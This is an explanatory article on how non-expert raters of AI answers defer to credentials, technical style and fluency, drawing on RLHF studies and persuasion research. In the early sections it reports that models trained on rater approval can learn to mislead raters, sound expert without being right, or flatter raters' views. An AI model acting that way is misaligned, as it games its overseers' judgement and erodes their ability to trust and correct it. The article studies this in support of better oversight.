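# When non-expert overseers trust credentials and fluency instead of checking AI reasoning

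## What does a human rater of AI answers do, and what can a non-expert check?

Human raters score or compare the answers of AI systems. Developers use the ratings to measure how good a model is and to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the answers concern medicine, law, mathematics or programming, and a rater often doesn't know enough to tell without help whether such an answer is correct. Such a rater is a non-expert overseer. Non-expert overseers may judge an answer by whether it sounds expert, and if training rewards the answers they choose, a model could learn to sound expert without being right more often. Researchers have measured some steps in this process directly, inferred others from older psychology research, and left some untested.

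A question about medical testing shows the difficulty a rater faces. In some population, 5 in every 10,000 people carry a virus. A rapid test is positive for 80% of people who have the virus and negative for 98% of people who don't. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The rater sees two answers. The first is plain. Of 10,000 people, 5 have the virus, and the test finds 4 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,995, about 200 people. So about 4 of 204 positive results, or 2%, are real. The second answer opens with "from a clinical epidemiology standpoint" and refers to a diagnostics handbook. It derives a positive likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.02 = 40, classes this as strong evidence, and converts odds of 40 to 1 into a 97.6% probability of infection.

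The first answer is right. The figures come from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, as cited in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026). The second answer is made up, but its mistake is common. Its arithmetic is correct, but it starts from the wrong odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 40, and the answer applies that factor to even odds, as if half the population had the virus. The real starting odds are 5 to 9,995, and multiplying those by 40 gives the same 2% as the first answer.

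Few people could work out the right figure themselves. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. On a multiple-choice problem about a rapid test, 70.9% picked one of the three wrong answers, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. On a separate problem about a PCR test, which required participants to write in the number, 93.0% were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The researchers explain that such errors arise mostly in setting up the problem and rarely in the arithmetic. Participants did not choose between two finished answers, so the study does not show how people would vote on the pair above, but it suggests that most would lack the knowledge to tell which answer is right.

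A rater can check an answer, which means judging it by its reasoning or evidence. Here that could mean redoing the counts, or noticing that the second answer never uses the 5 in 10,000. The alternative is deference, which means accepting an answer because of its source or apparent expertise, without checking it. Raters who defer rely on surface cues, which are features a reader can notice without following the reasoning, such as length, jargon, a confident tone or a formula. A credential cue is a surface cue that marks the source as qualified, such as a degree, a job title, an institution or a citation. The second answer has two credential cues, the appeal to epidemiology and the handbook, while the first has none.

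### From votes to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. First, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so it can score new answers without a person reading them. Finally, they adjust the original model until it tends to produce answers that score highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step for combining votes when several people rate the same answer, and points out that some newer methods train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), human ratings are now one of several training signals, and AI models do a growing share of the comparing.

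For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn and to pick the more helpful and honest one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. To decide which workers to keep, the researchers reviewed the roughly 20 who had supplied about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their side of the conversation was, because that was easier to assess than the quality of their votes. The workers' choices later turned out to match the researchers' own only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

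Bai and colleagues told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Opening a link takes no expertise, so a rater who is able to check something may still not do it.

The reward model is trained only on the votes and the texts. In one example from the same work, it scored two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a search. The other cites a government website and explains, in clear and orderly prose, that there are 270 electors in all. (There are 538, and a candidate needs a majority of 270.) The reward model scored the second reply far higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote both replies by hand and the reward model had learned only from machine-written ones, which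 Bai and colleagues suggest may be why it failed so badly. Still, the few confident misjudgements on that set of test questions all favoured a well-written, subtly wrong reply over an honest but unhelpful one.

### Approval is not correctness

For some requests, the developer wants to know what the rater prefers. For example, it is largely up to readers which of two birthday poems is nicer. Coyne distinguishes cases where raters represent the public, with some authority to decide how a system should behave, from cases where they supply evidence about a fact. To give evidence about a fact, a person normally needs some standing, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. If most raters voted for the answer 97.6%, the person with the positive test would be no more likely to have the virus.

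Approval is a rater's verdict that an answer is correct, or that it is the better of two. Correctness is whether the answer is right by an independent standard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness against an answer key that several readers had agreed on without a time limit and, for computer programs, a full set of tests. Such a standard also lets researchers calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

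| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Approval is 70% and correctness is 60%. The rater approved 20 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 50%, and rejected 10 correct ones, misjudging 30 answers in total. If the wrong answers become more polished and the rater approves 30 of them instead of 20, approval rises to 80% and the false positive rate to 75%, while correctness stays at 60%.

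A developer who has only ratings sees only the bottom row of the table, and cannot tell from it whether a model has improved or its errors have become harder to spot. Checking whether raters agree does not help much either, because two people who both judge by polish will agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a similar problem with reward models, which developers test against ratings held back from training. If those ratings come from the same affected group of people, the test cannot reveal the bias. A pairwise vote provides even less information than the table, since one answer wins even when both are wrong.

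### What a layperson can and cannot check

Some checks require patience more than expert knowledge. A layperson can see whether an answer contradicts itself, redo simple arithmetic, look up whether a cited article exists, and run code on an easy input to see whether the output is right. The raters Wen and colleagues recruited did several of these checks. They easily caught an argument that started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Those who judged programs wrote their own tests, averaging 2.4 simple ones per program in a pilot study.

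An answer can pass such checks and still be wrong. The full set of tests for those programming problems averaged 34, so a program can pass two or three easy ones and fail others. A cited article can exist without supporting the claim. Raters had trouble with arguments that quoted real fragments of the source text selectively, even when they had the text and tried to verify the quotation. These raters had relevant experience. Those on the programming task were computing and engineering students who knew the programming language, and those on the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. A layperson with a medical question would presumably do worse, though Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' ability and so could not test this.

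A non-expert usually can't tell whether a method suits the problem, whether something important is missing, or whether a specialist claim is true. Judging the answers to the virus question requires the first two. A rater who checks the second answer's arithmetic will find no mistakes and may become more confident in the answer. To see the error, the rater must know that the calculation should include prevalence, and a non-expert doesn't know this. Because the question states the prevalence, an alert rater might still wonder why the answer ignores it, but would have no reason to if the question had left the figure out.

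The way an answer is written also affects what a layperson can check. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* describes a 1995 finding by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage that people handle such problems better when they get whole counts (5 people in 10,000) instead of percentages. The plain answer above uses counts, so a reader with no statistics can follow it line by line. A technical answer can be just as correct without giving that reader anything they can check.

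### What time and pay do to checking

These checks are feasible only if the rater has time to make them. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per question on the reading task, with source passages of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need a quarter of an hour to read that much, so the raters could not have read everything even though they used the full three minutes.

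Commercial raters can have similarly little time. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reported deadlines as short as three minutes and pay as low as $14 an hour for people assessing answers on subjects that included medication doses. Their guidelines for judging helpfulness included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". A later Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, reposted on casilli.fr as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes raters of Google's Gemini model who chose between two responses according to a set of guidelines. One said her time for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of around 500 words each had shrunk from 30 minutes a task to 15. Pay started at $16 an hour. Another rater had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he said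 he had "no knowledge".

For a time, those raters could skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new guidance in December 2024 told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note instead. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings help measure its systems but don't directly change its algorithms. If so, the raters' experience shows what rating under pressure is like, but not that their ratings trained Gemini. When an answer is outside a rater's field, the parts the rater understands will often be its tone, layout and length.

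These accounts come from a small number of workers at one company's suppliers, and the labour market has changed since. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with recent advanced degrees. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. That figure covers everything from transcription to expert work, and workers may not receive the advertised rate, but $14 an hour is probably a poor guide to current pay.

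Higher pay does not by itself make raters check more. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers collect human judgements, reports that strict viewing-time limits lower performance and that a flat fee per item is a problem when items differ in difficulty. A rater on a flat fee loses money by spending longer on hard items. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may fall back on heuristics or superficial features. Wen and colleagues rewarded care by paying their readers $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but a developer can use that scheme only on questions it already knows the answer to.

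### Sycophancy and automation bias

A rater can also approve a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with how expert it looks. One is sycophancy, a fault in the answer, which flatters the rater's own view. If the rater had written "I'm almost certain I'm infected" and the model agreed, the rater might prefer the 97.6% answer because it was welcome, whether its wording was plain or technical. Another is automation bias, a habit of the person, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. They expect inappropriate deference to grow when people believe that the system knows more than they do, and remark that even trained judges may assume a model is highly competent because they are being paid to evaluate it.

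When a rater compares two AI answers, automation bias alone cannot explain which one they prefer, because a machine wrote both. It matters more when the rater must accept or reject a single answer. To help tell the causes apart, an experiment could swap the styles, putting the correct answer in the language of clinical epidemiology and the wrong one in everyday words, while holding the rater's stated opinion fixed. If the votes move with the technical language, the raters are responding to signs of expertise. If the votes stay with the wrong answer, 97.6%, there is another cause, perhaps sycophancy or an honest mistake about the statistics. Outside such an experiment the causes can reinforce each other, since an answer that sounds like a specialist's gives raters one more reason to trust the machine's judgment over their own.

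## When do people judge an argument by the speaker's credentials?

Psychologists studied deference long before AI, mostly by giving people the same text under different names. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked students in a Yale history course to read four short articles on disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its author or publication. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

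Across the four topics, a trusted name moved opinion towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases (shifts towards it minus shifts away), compared with 6.6% for a distrusted name. The students took in the facts about equally well either way, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly, so the name seems to have affected how they judged the facts. Hovland and Weiss also asked whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion, which is much the same judgement that a rater of AI answers has to make. Among students who already agreed with the conclusion, 71.7% said yes when the article carried a trusted name and 51.2% when it carried a distrusted one.

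The before-and-after figures come from only 61 students, and the effect was uneven. Oppenheimer's name produced a net opinion change of 36% on submarines, and *Pravda*'s produced none. But on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine. Readers presumably distrusted *Pravda* more for its motives than for ignorance, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of expertise. The effect also faded within four weeks, as students came to separate the content from its source. This fading wouldn't help with AI ratings, because raters vote straight after reading.

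### Two accounts of when credentials matter

Around 1980, psychologists proposed two theories to explain when people give more weight to a speaker's credentials than to the argument. Both are called dual-process accounts because each describes two ways people form an opinion from a message.

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking about the merits of the arguments. People who elaborate a lot take the central route, and their opinion depends mainly on how good the arguments seem. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's title or looks. A lack of either motivation or ability to think through the arguments can push people towards cues. Raters who are bored or can't follow an argument should therefore be more likely to rely on credentials.

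Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar division. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) contrasts systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, with heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts' statements can usually be trusted. The rule saves effort, but people who rely on it will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently on a closer look. Chaiken expects people to work through the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

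Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator first praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether he had praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded when he had praised undergraduates, and the number of arguments made no difference. However, a reader can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them, so the number of arguments may itself have worked as a surface cue.

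The two models both allow the routes to run at once (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999, *Persuasion by a Single Route*), but they differ on how the routes combine. In the elaboration likelihood model, the harder a person thinks about the arguments, the less they rely on a credential as a shortcut. In Chaiken's model, reliance on the credential and thought about the arguments can vary independently. Careful reading may override the credential, or the credential may persuade in addition to the arguments. The credential may also bias the reading, so that an argument looks better because an expert made it.

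Petty and Cacioppo agree that careful thinking can be biased too. This matters for ratings because a conscientious rater could read every line and still favour the expert. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran in which people read about an answering machine in text credited to either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart brochure. The source biased careful readers' view of the arguments only when those arguments were mixed or ambiguous. Many technical arguments probably look ambiguous to a non-expert, whatever their real quality.

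### The exam experiment

The best-known test of these ideas separately varied the strength of the arguments, their source and the listener's stake in the issue. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The two versions were the same length, and each made eight arguments.

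Half of the students heard that the proposal came from a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor, and half heard that it came from a class at a local high school. Their personal stake also varied, because some heard that the changes would take effect the following year, when they could face the exam themselves, and others heard that the changes were ten years away.

The table shows average support for the exam in units of roughly one standard deviation. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

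| | High stake, expert source | High stake, school class | Low stake, expert source | Low stake, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the students had a stake, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 units on average, and the expert source added only about 0.1. When they had no stake, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. In that case, an expert's weak arguments did better than the school class's strong ones (0.25 against −0.12), though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates are rough because each group had only about 18 students. The source's larger effect at low stakes was only just statistically significant, while the evidence that argument quality mattered more at high stakes was somewhat stronger.

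The experiment did not measure whether the arguments were correct. Petty and colleagues chose the strong arguments because students in an earlier test had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts, and nobody established whether the exam was a good idea. The high-stake students were therefore sensitive to how convincing students find an argument on reflection, which can differ from whether it is right.

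Petty and colleagues also asked the students to rate how qualified the speaker was, from 1 to 11. The students rated the commission 6.8 and the school class 5.7, a difference of 1.1. Argument quality made a larger difference, with ratings of 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones, a gap of 2.7. So the students inferred expertise more from what they heard than from what the researchers had told them about the source. Readers may likewise credit an AI answer with expertise because of its arguments, even when no expert is named as its source.

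### Experts in front of juries

The arguments about the exam were easy to follow, so Petty and colleagues tested low motivation rather than low ability. Jury research is more relevant to non-expert overseers, because jurors must often choose between scientists whose work they don't understand.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a person's illness. The researchers varied how complex the testimony was and how strong the expert's credentials were. The better-qualified expert was more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content. Both dual-process accounts predict that people who can't follow an argument will rely on credentials in this way. However,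 each of the four versions of the trial had only 13 or 14 jurors, and an effect found in so small a sample may be exaggerated.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, used a similar dispute but gave one side a better study. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six, which heard two experts with similar credentials disagree over whether PCBs had caused a worker's colon cancer. One expert described a study in rats that had a control group, a realistic way of giving the doses, and peer review. The other expert's study had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study and counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with that study.

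Every jury heard lawyers question the experts' credentials, fees and record of testifying. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study, and those jurors were more confident in the accurate verdict. On a 22-point scale, they averaged 16.3 before discussion and 17.5 afterwards, compared with 15.3 and 16.5 for the other jurors. The one-point difference was statistically significant but modest, given that a lawyer had told the jurors what was wrong with the study.

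In discussion, 80% of the jurors' comments about the experts concerned the content of the testimony. Another 14% concerned the experts themselves, and juries with a larger share of these comments were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues attribute this to jurors who already favoured the better study. Other jurors found them more persuasive when they added remarks about the experts, but only in juries that had heard about the flaws.

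The evidence for this result is weak. It comes from 32 juries and barely reaches statistical significance, and the researchers did not control what jurors discussed. Less than a third of the remarks about the experts concerned their credentials, and the rest were about fees, manner and similar matters. Even if the effect is real, it depends on someone in the room having recognised the better evidence first, and a rater who votes alone has no one else to do that.

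Jurors judge expert evidence somewhat better when they are given more detail about it. In two experiments with 456 people, Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, presented detailed testimony from a psychologist on whether a convicted murderer would be violent again. In the better version, the psychologist had interviewed the man for 15 hours and had a tested record of accuracy, while in the worse one, the psychologist had interviewed him once for half an hour and had no such record. People found the better evidence more persuasive, but they also gave lower ratings to an arrogant, unfriendly expert whatever the quality of the evidence. The better psychologist also had a doctorate from Yale, so the experiments do not show that people could judge the method without the credentials.

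### What a degree adds by itself

Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, cite a meta-analysis of persuasion experiments in which perceived expertise influenced judgements more than any other feature of a source. They also warn that experimenters often change several features at once. An "expert" may have a higher degree, a better job, more experience and more years than the "non-expert", so averaging the results of such experiments can't isolate the effect of the degree.

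Their own three experiments, with 1,853 online participants in total, varied the degree separately. Participants read about a murder trial in which a molecular biologist, who had either a PhD or a bachelor's degree, testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the defendant's. In all three experiments, participants rated the biologist with the PhD as more expert, but the degree explained only 1% or 2% of the variation in those ratings and had no significant effect on verdicts.

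Participants' satisfaction with the explanation did predict their verdicts. For each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale, the odds of siding with the expert were 1.4 to 1.9 times as high. This is a correlation, and some participants may have found the evidence against the defendant more satisfying because they were already convinced of his guilt.

In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues therefore rewrote the testimony to be hesitant, casual and less clear, but kept its conclusion and the basis for it. Satisfaction fell from 6.06 to 5.67, and participants also rated the biologist as less expert. Changing the style affected perceived expertise somewhat more than changing the biologist's degree did. The style had no significant overall effect on verdicts, although participants who thought the biologist more expert were more likely to vote guilty.

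These results make a title alone look less persuasive than the earlier experiments suggest. But the credentials compared here differed much less, since a court would accept either biologist as an expert, while few people would treat a school class and a national commission as equals. No second expert contradicted the biologist, so participants never had to decide which of two specialists to believe. For AI answers, the finding about style is more troubling, because a model's style can change without any gain in knowledge.

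### Are credentials just another kind of evidence?

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division into two routes. In one of their examples, an environmental specialist called Dr Smith argues that freon, a refrigerant, destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be banned. One reader believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, notes that Smith is an expert, and accepts it too. Both readers combine a general rule with a fact to reach a conclusion. On this view, credentials and arguments are both evidence, and people process them in the same way. (Whether the second reader's rule is a reasonable one is a separate question.)

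If that is right, the exam experiment needs another explanation, and Kruglanski and Thompson offer one. The students learned about the source first and in a few words, while the arguments came later and took much longer. Unmotivated students may have used the source because it was easy to take in rather than because it was a credential. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 leading dual-process experiments and judged that in every one, the cue was easier to process than the arguments.

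They then made the credentials take more effort to process. Students read an educator's one-page résumé before reading his letter in favour of the same kind of exam. The résumé showed experience either in curriculum studies or in physical education for young children. On a scale from −4 to 4, students with a high stake rated the exam 0.22 when the letter came from the curriculum specialist and −0.95 when it came from the physical educator. Ratings from students with a low stake did not differ reliably. This pattern is the reverse of what Petty and colleagues had found.

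Further experiments supported the same explanation. When students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind, the long résumé no longer had a reliable effect, but a two-sentence version had an effect whether or not they were distracted. Another experiment used no credentials, only two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. People responded to the quality of the short arguments when the stakes were low and to the quality of the long ones when the stakes were high.

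The elaboration likelihood model can account for this. Petty and Cacioppo hold that the same fact can be a cue for someone who is hardly thinking and an argument for someone who is thinking hard, so credentials need not act only as a shortcut. A page-long résumé also takes too much reading to be much of a shortcut. Another possible reply is that the résumé biased how motivated students read the letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this by having students list their thoughts. Thoughts about the letter's arguments did not account for the effect of the long résumé, but they did account for the effect of the short one, as the dual-process accounts would predict.

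The article drew fifteen commentaries, including ones by Petty, Chaiken and their colleagues, and *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999) replied to them. The experiments are good evidence that earlier researchers had confused the type of information with how easy it was to use. They don't establish how many processes there are, partly because a model in which a credential can play several roles is consistent with either result.

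On either view, a hurried person rating AI answers will tend to rely on a phrase such as "from a clinical epidemiology standpoint", because it takes a second to read and the derivation after it may take minutes. The single-route view also implies that a short, simple reason should be able to compete with a credential. In the last experiment, replacing two weak one-sentence arguments with two strong ones raised low-stake students' support from 0.93 to 2.20.

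### From jurors to raters

A rater faces both conditions that favour deference. The content is hard, as in the complex version of the PCB trial, and the rater has little personal stake because they will not take the medicine or run the program. When many people supply ratings, each also has less responsibility, and Petty and colleagues expected the number of people sharing an evaluation to affect how much each one thinks. None of these experiments varied difficulty and personal stake together, so how the two combine is a guess.

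Unlike most of these participants, raters are hired to evaluate. The Missouri students thought they were helping to rate recordings for broadcast quality, and gave their opinion of the exam as if it were a side issue. Someone whose job is to find the better answer should look harder at the arguments. Chaiken expected people to do so when their judgement has important consequences for others, as with jurors' verdicts. The time Salerno's juries spent on content is consistent with that expectation.

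Instructions can motivate raters without giving them the knowledge they need to check an argument. A rater who tries hard and still can't follow the derivation is in the same position as Cooper's jurors, who also had to reach a verdict. Instructions also don't always remove the influence of a name. The Yale students were influenced by one even though they were asked directly whether the facts supported the conclusion.

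The credentials also differ. In these experiments they belonged to a person or an institution, and the researchers could change them without changing the words. When a rater compares two answers from the same model, the source is identical, so any sign of expertise has to come from the text. The 1981 ratings of the speaker's qualifications and the 2025 rewriting of the testimony are the most relevant results here, because in both, people inferred expertise from what they heard or read. But they were judging human speakers, and a rater who knows that a machine wrote the answer may give less weight to its professional tone.

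## Why do smooth or technical explanations seem truer than they are?

Psychologists have found that ease of reading and technical language can each raise a reader's opinion of a text without making it more accurate. These findings are hard to reconcile because technical language usually makes a text harder to read.

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to take in. In *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017) list several sources of it, including clear type, familiar words, simple grammar and names that are easy to pronounce. Fluency also depends on the reader, so a pathologist may easily read a sentence that a layperson has to give up on.

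### From ease to belief

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) explains why a claim that is easy to take in could seem truer. When people read a claim, they also notice how easy it was to take in. Some of that ease is a fair sign of truth, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But some of it comes from clear print or from having seen the claim before. People notice the ease more readily than its cause, so they tend to attribute all of it to the claim itself, which then seems right.

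If readers mistake the source of the feeling, giving them another explanation for it should weaken the effect. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) tested this in *Is it all about the feeling?* using repeated statements, which people tend to process more easily and rate as truer. They falsely told some participants that images flashed too briefly to notice might be changing their mood. Those participants were less inclined than the others to rate repeated statements as truer.

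People may take ease of processing as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterwards they rated easy statements as less true. Participants who had learned this from the colour contrast of the text also applied it to repeated statements, which are easy in a different way. So a reader who relies on fluency is using a cue that has worked before. A rater who never finds out which smooth answers were wrong has little chance to learn when that cue misleads.

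### Which fluency effects have held up?

In the classic experiment on print, Reber and Schwarz (1999, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

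Statements that are easier to read may not seem truer. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the colour contrast of statements in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that they were easier to read, but contrast had no effect on judgements of truth. After combining their results with published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on judgements of truth may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

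The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

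Most of these experiments use statements that participants are unlikely to know are true or false, so they are in the same position as a non-expert overseer. But Ye and colleagues report that the effect also appears when people know the subject or are rewarded for accuracy. It is less reliable for extremely implausible claims. Raters usually read an answer only once, so repetition would matter mainly when the answer contains a claim they have seen or heard elsewhere. This probably gives a wrong answer that repeats a popular misconception an advantage over a right answer that contradicts it.

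Psychologists have also proposed that hard-to-read text makes people slow down and think. In some experiments, people who read questions in an awkward font were more likely to reconsider their first answer and get it right. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, note that later research has cast doubt on how robust this effect is, and that the unusual font may simply have attracted attention. Making AI answers harder to read is therefore not a promising way to make raters more careful.

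Fluency may also matter only by comparison. Stump and colleagues describe an experiment in which ease affected truth ratings only when participants saw a mix of easy and difficult statements. If AI answers work the same way, smooth prose would influence votes when one answer is smoother than the other, and matter less when a model writes everything equally well.

### Long words and brain scans

The fluency account predicts that people will judge a text less favourably if its wording is difficult, and a well-known set of experiments found this. Oppenheimer (2006) had people read simpler or more complex versions of essays, including some admissions essays. According to a summary by Okuhara and colleagues, complex wording and hard-to-read print made readers less willing to accept the applicant and lowered their opinion of the author's intelligence. These results suggest that a model would lose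 votes by using long words needlessly.

Experiments with neuroscience explanations seem to show the opposite. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation to rate from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also contained information about the brain that neuroscientists had judged irrelevant.

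The table paraphrases one of the 18 items, as given in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The finding to be explained is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when the true figure is 50%.

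| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to step out of their own viewpoint, so they assume others know what they know. | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to step out of their own viewpoint, so they assume others know what they know. | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

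Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts to rate good and bad explanations, some of which contained irrelevant neuroscience. For example, one added sentence about brain scans gave a location in the brain but no reason why people overestimate what others know. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

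Later work has mostly confirmed the effect but found it to be modest. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants in total. It found that irrelevant neuroscience gives laypeople a stronger sense of understanding without improving their understanding. The effect was larger when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience, which is closer to what a rater comparing two answers does. It was also larger for ratings of satisfaction than for ratings of how convincing a text was or for jury verdicts. A rater's vote could resemble any of these, depending on the instructions.

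Brain images, by contrast, seem to make explanations almost no more persuasive. An influential 2008 study reported that people found the reasoning in a science article better when a brain image accompanied it, but ten later experiments with the same materials found little or no effect. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* reviews this research and also finds little support for the claim that brain images are unusually persuasive. The effect of irrelevant neuroscience text has held up better.

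In the experiment closest to a rater's task, from *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people generally picked the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. So comparing explanations does not protect people from the effect when only the bad one contains irrelevant neuroscience. In another of these experiments, plain references to the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon, so the difficult vocabulary may not have been what attracted people.

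### What does expertise change?

Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 participants at six levels of expertise, from people without a high-school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each participant rated up to four explanations, one of each type. The researchers put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the rest of the explanation barely changed.

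Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap on a seven-point scale given that the bad explanations explained nothing. In the 2008 study, the averages were 0.88 and −0.28. Ratings also varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations.

The irrelevant sentence raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. As a rough estimate from the coefficients that Väth and colleagues report, adding it raised ratings among people with only a high-school diploma about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. The effect disappeared at around the level of a science degree, and for neuroscientists the sentence lowered ratings. These estimates assume that each step up in expertise has the same effect, and the lowest level had only 37 people.

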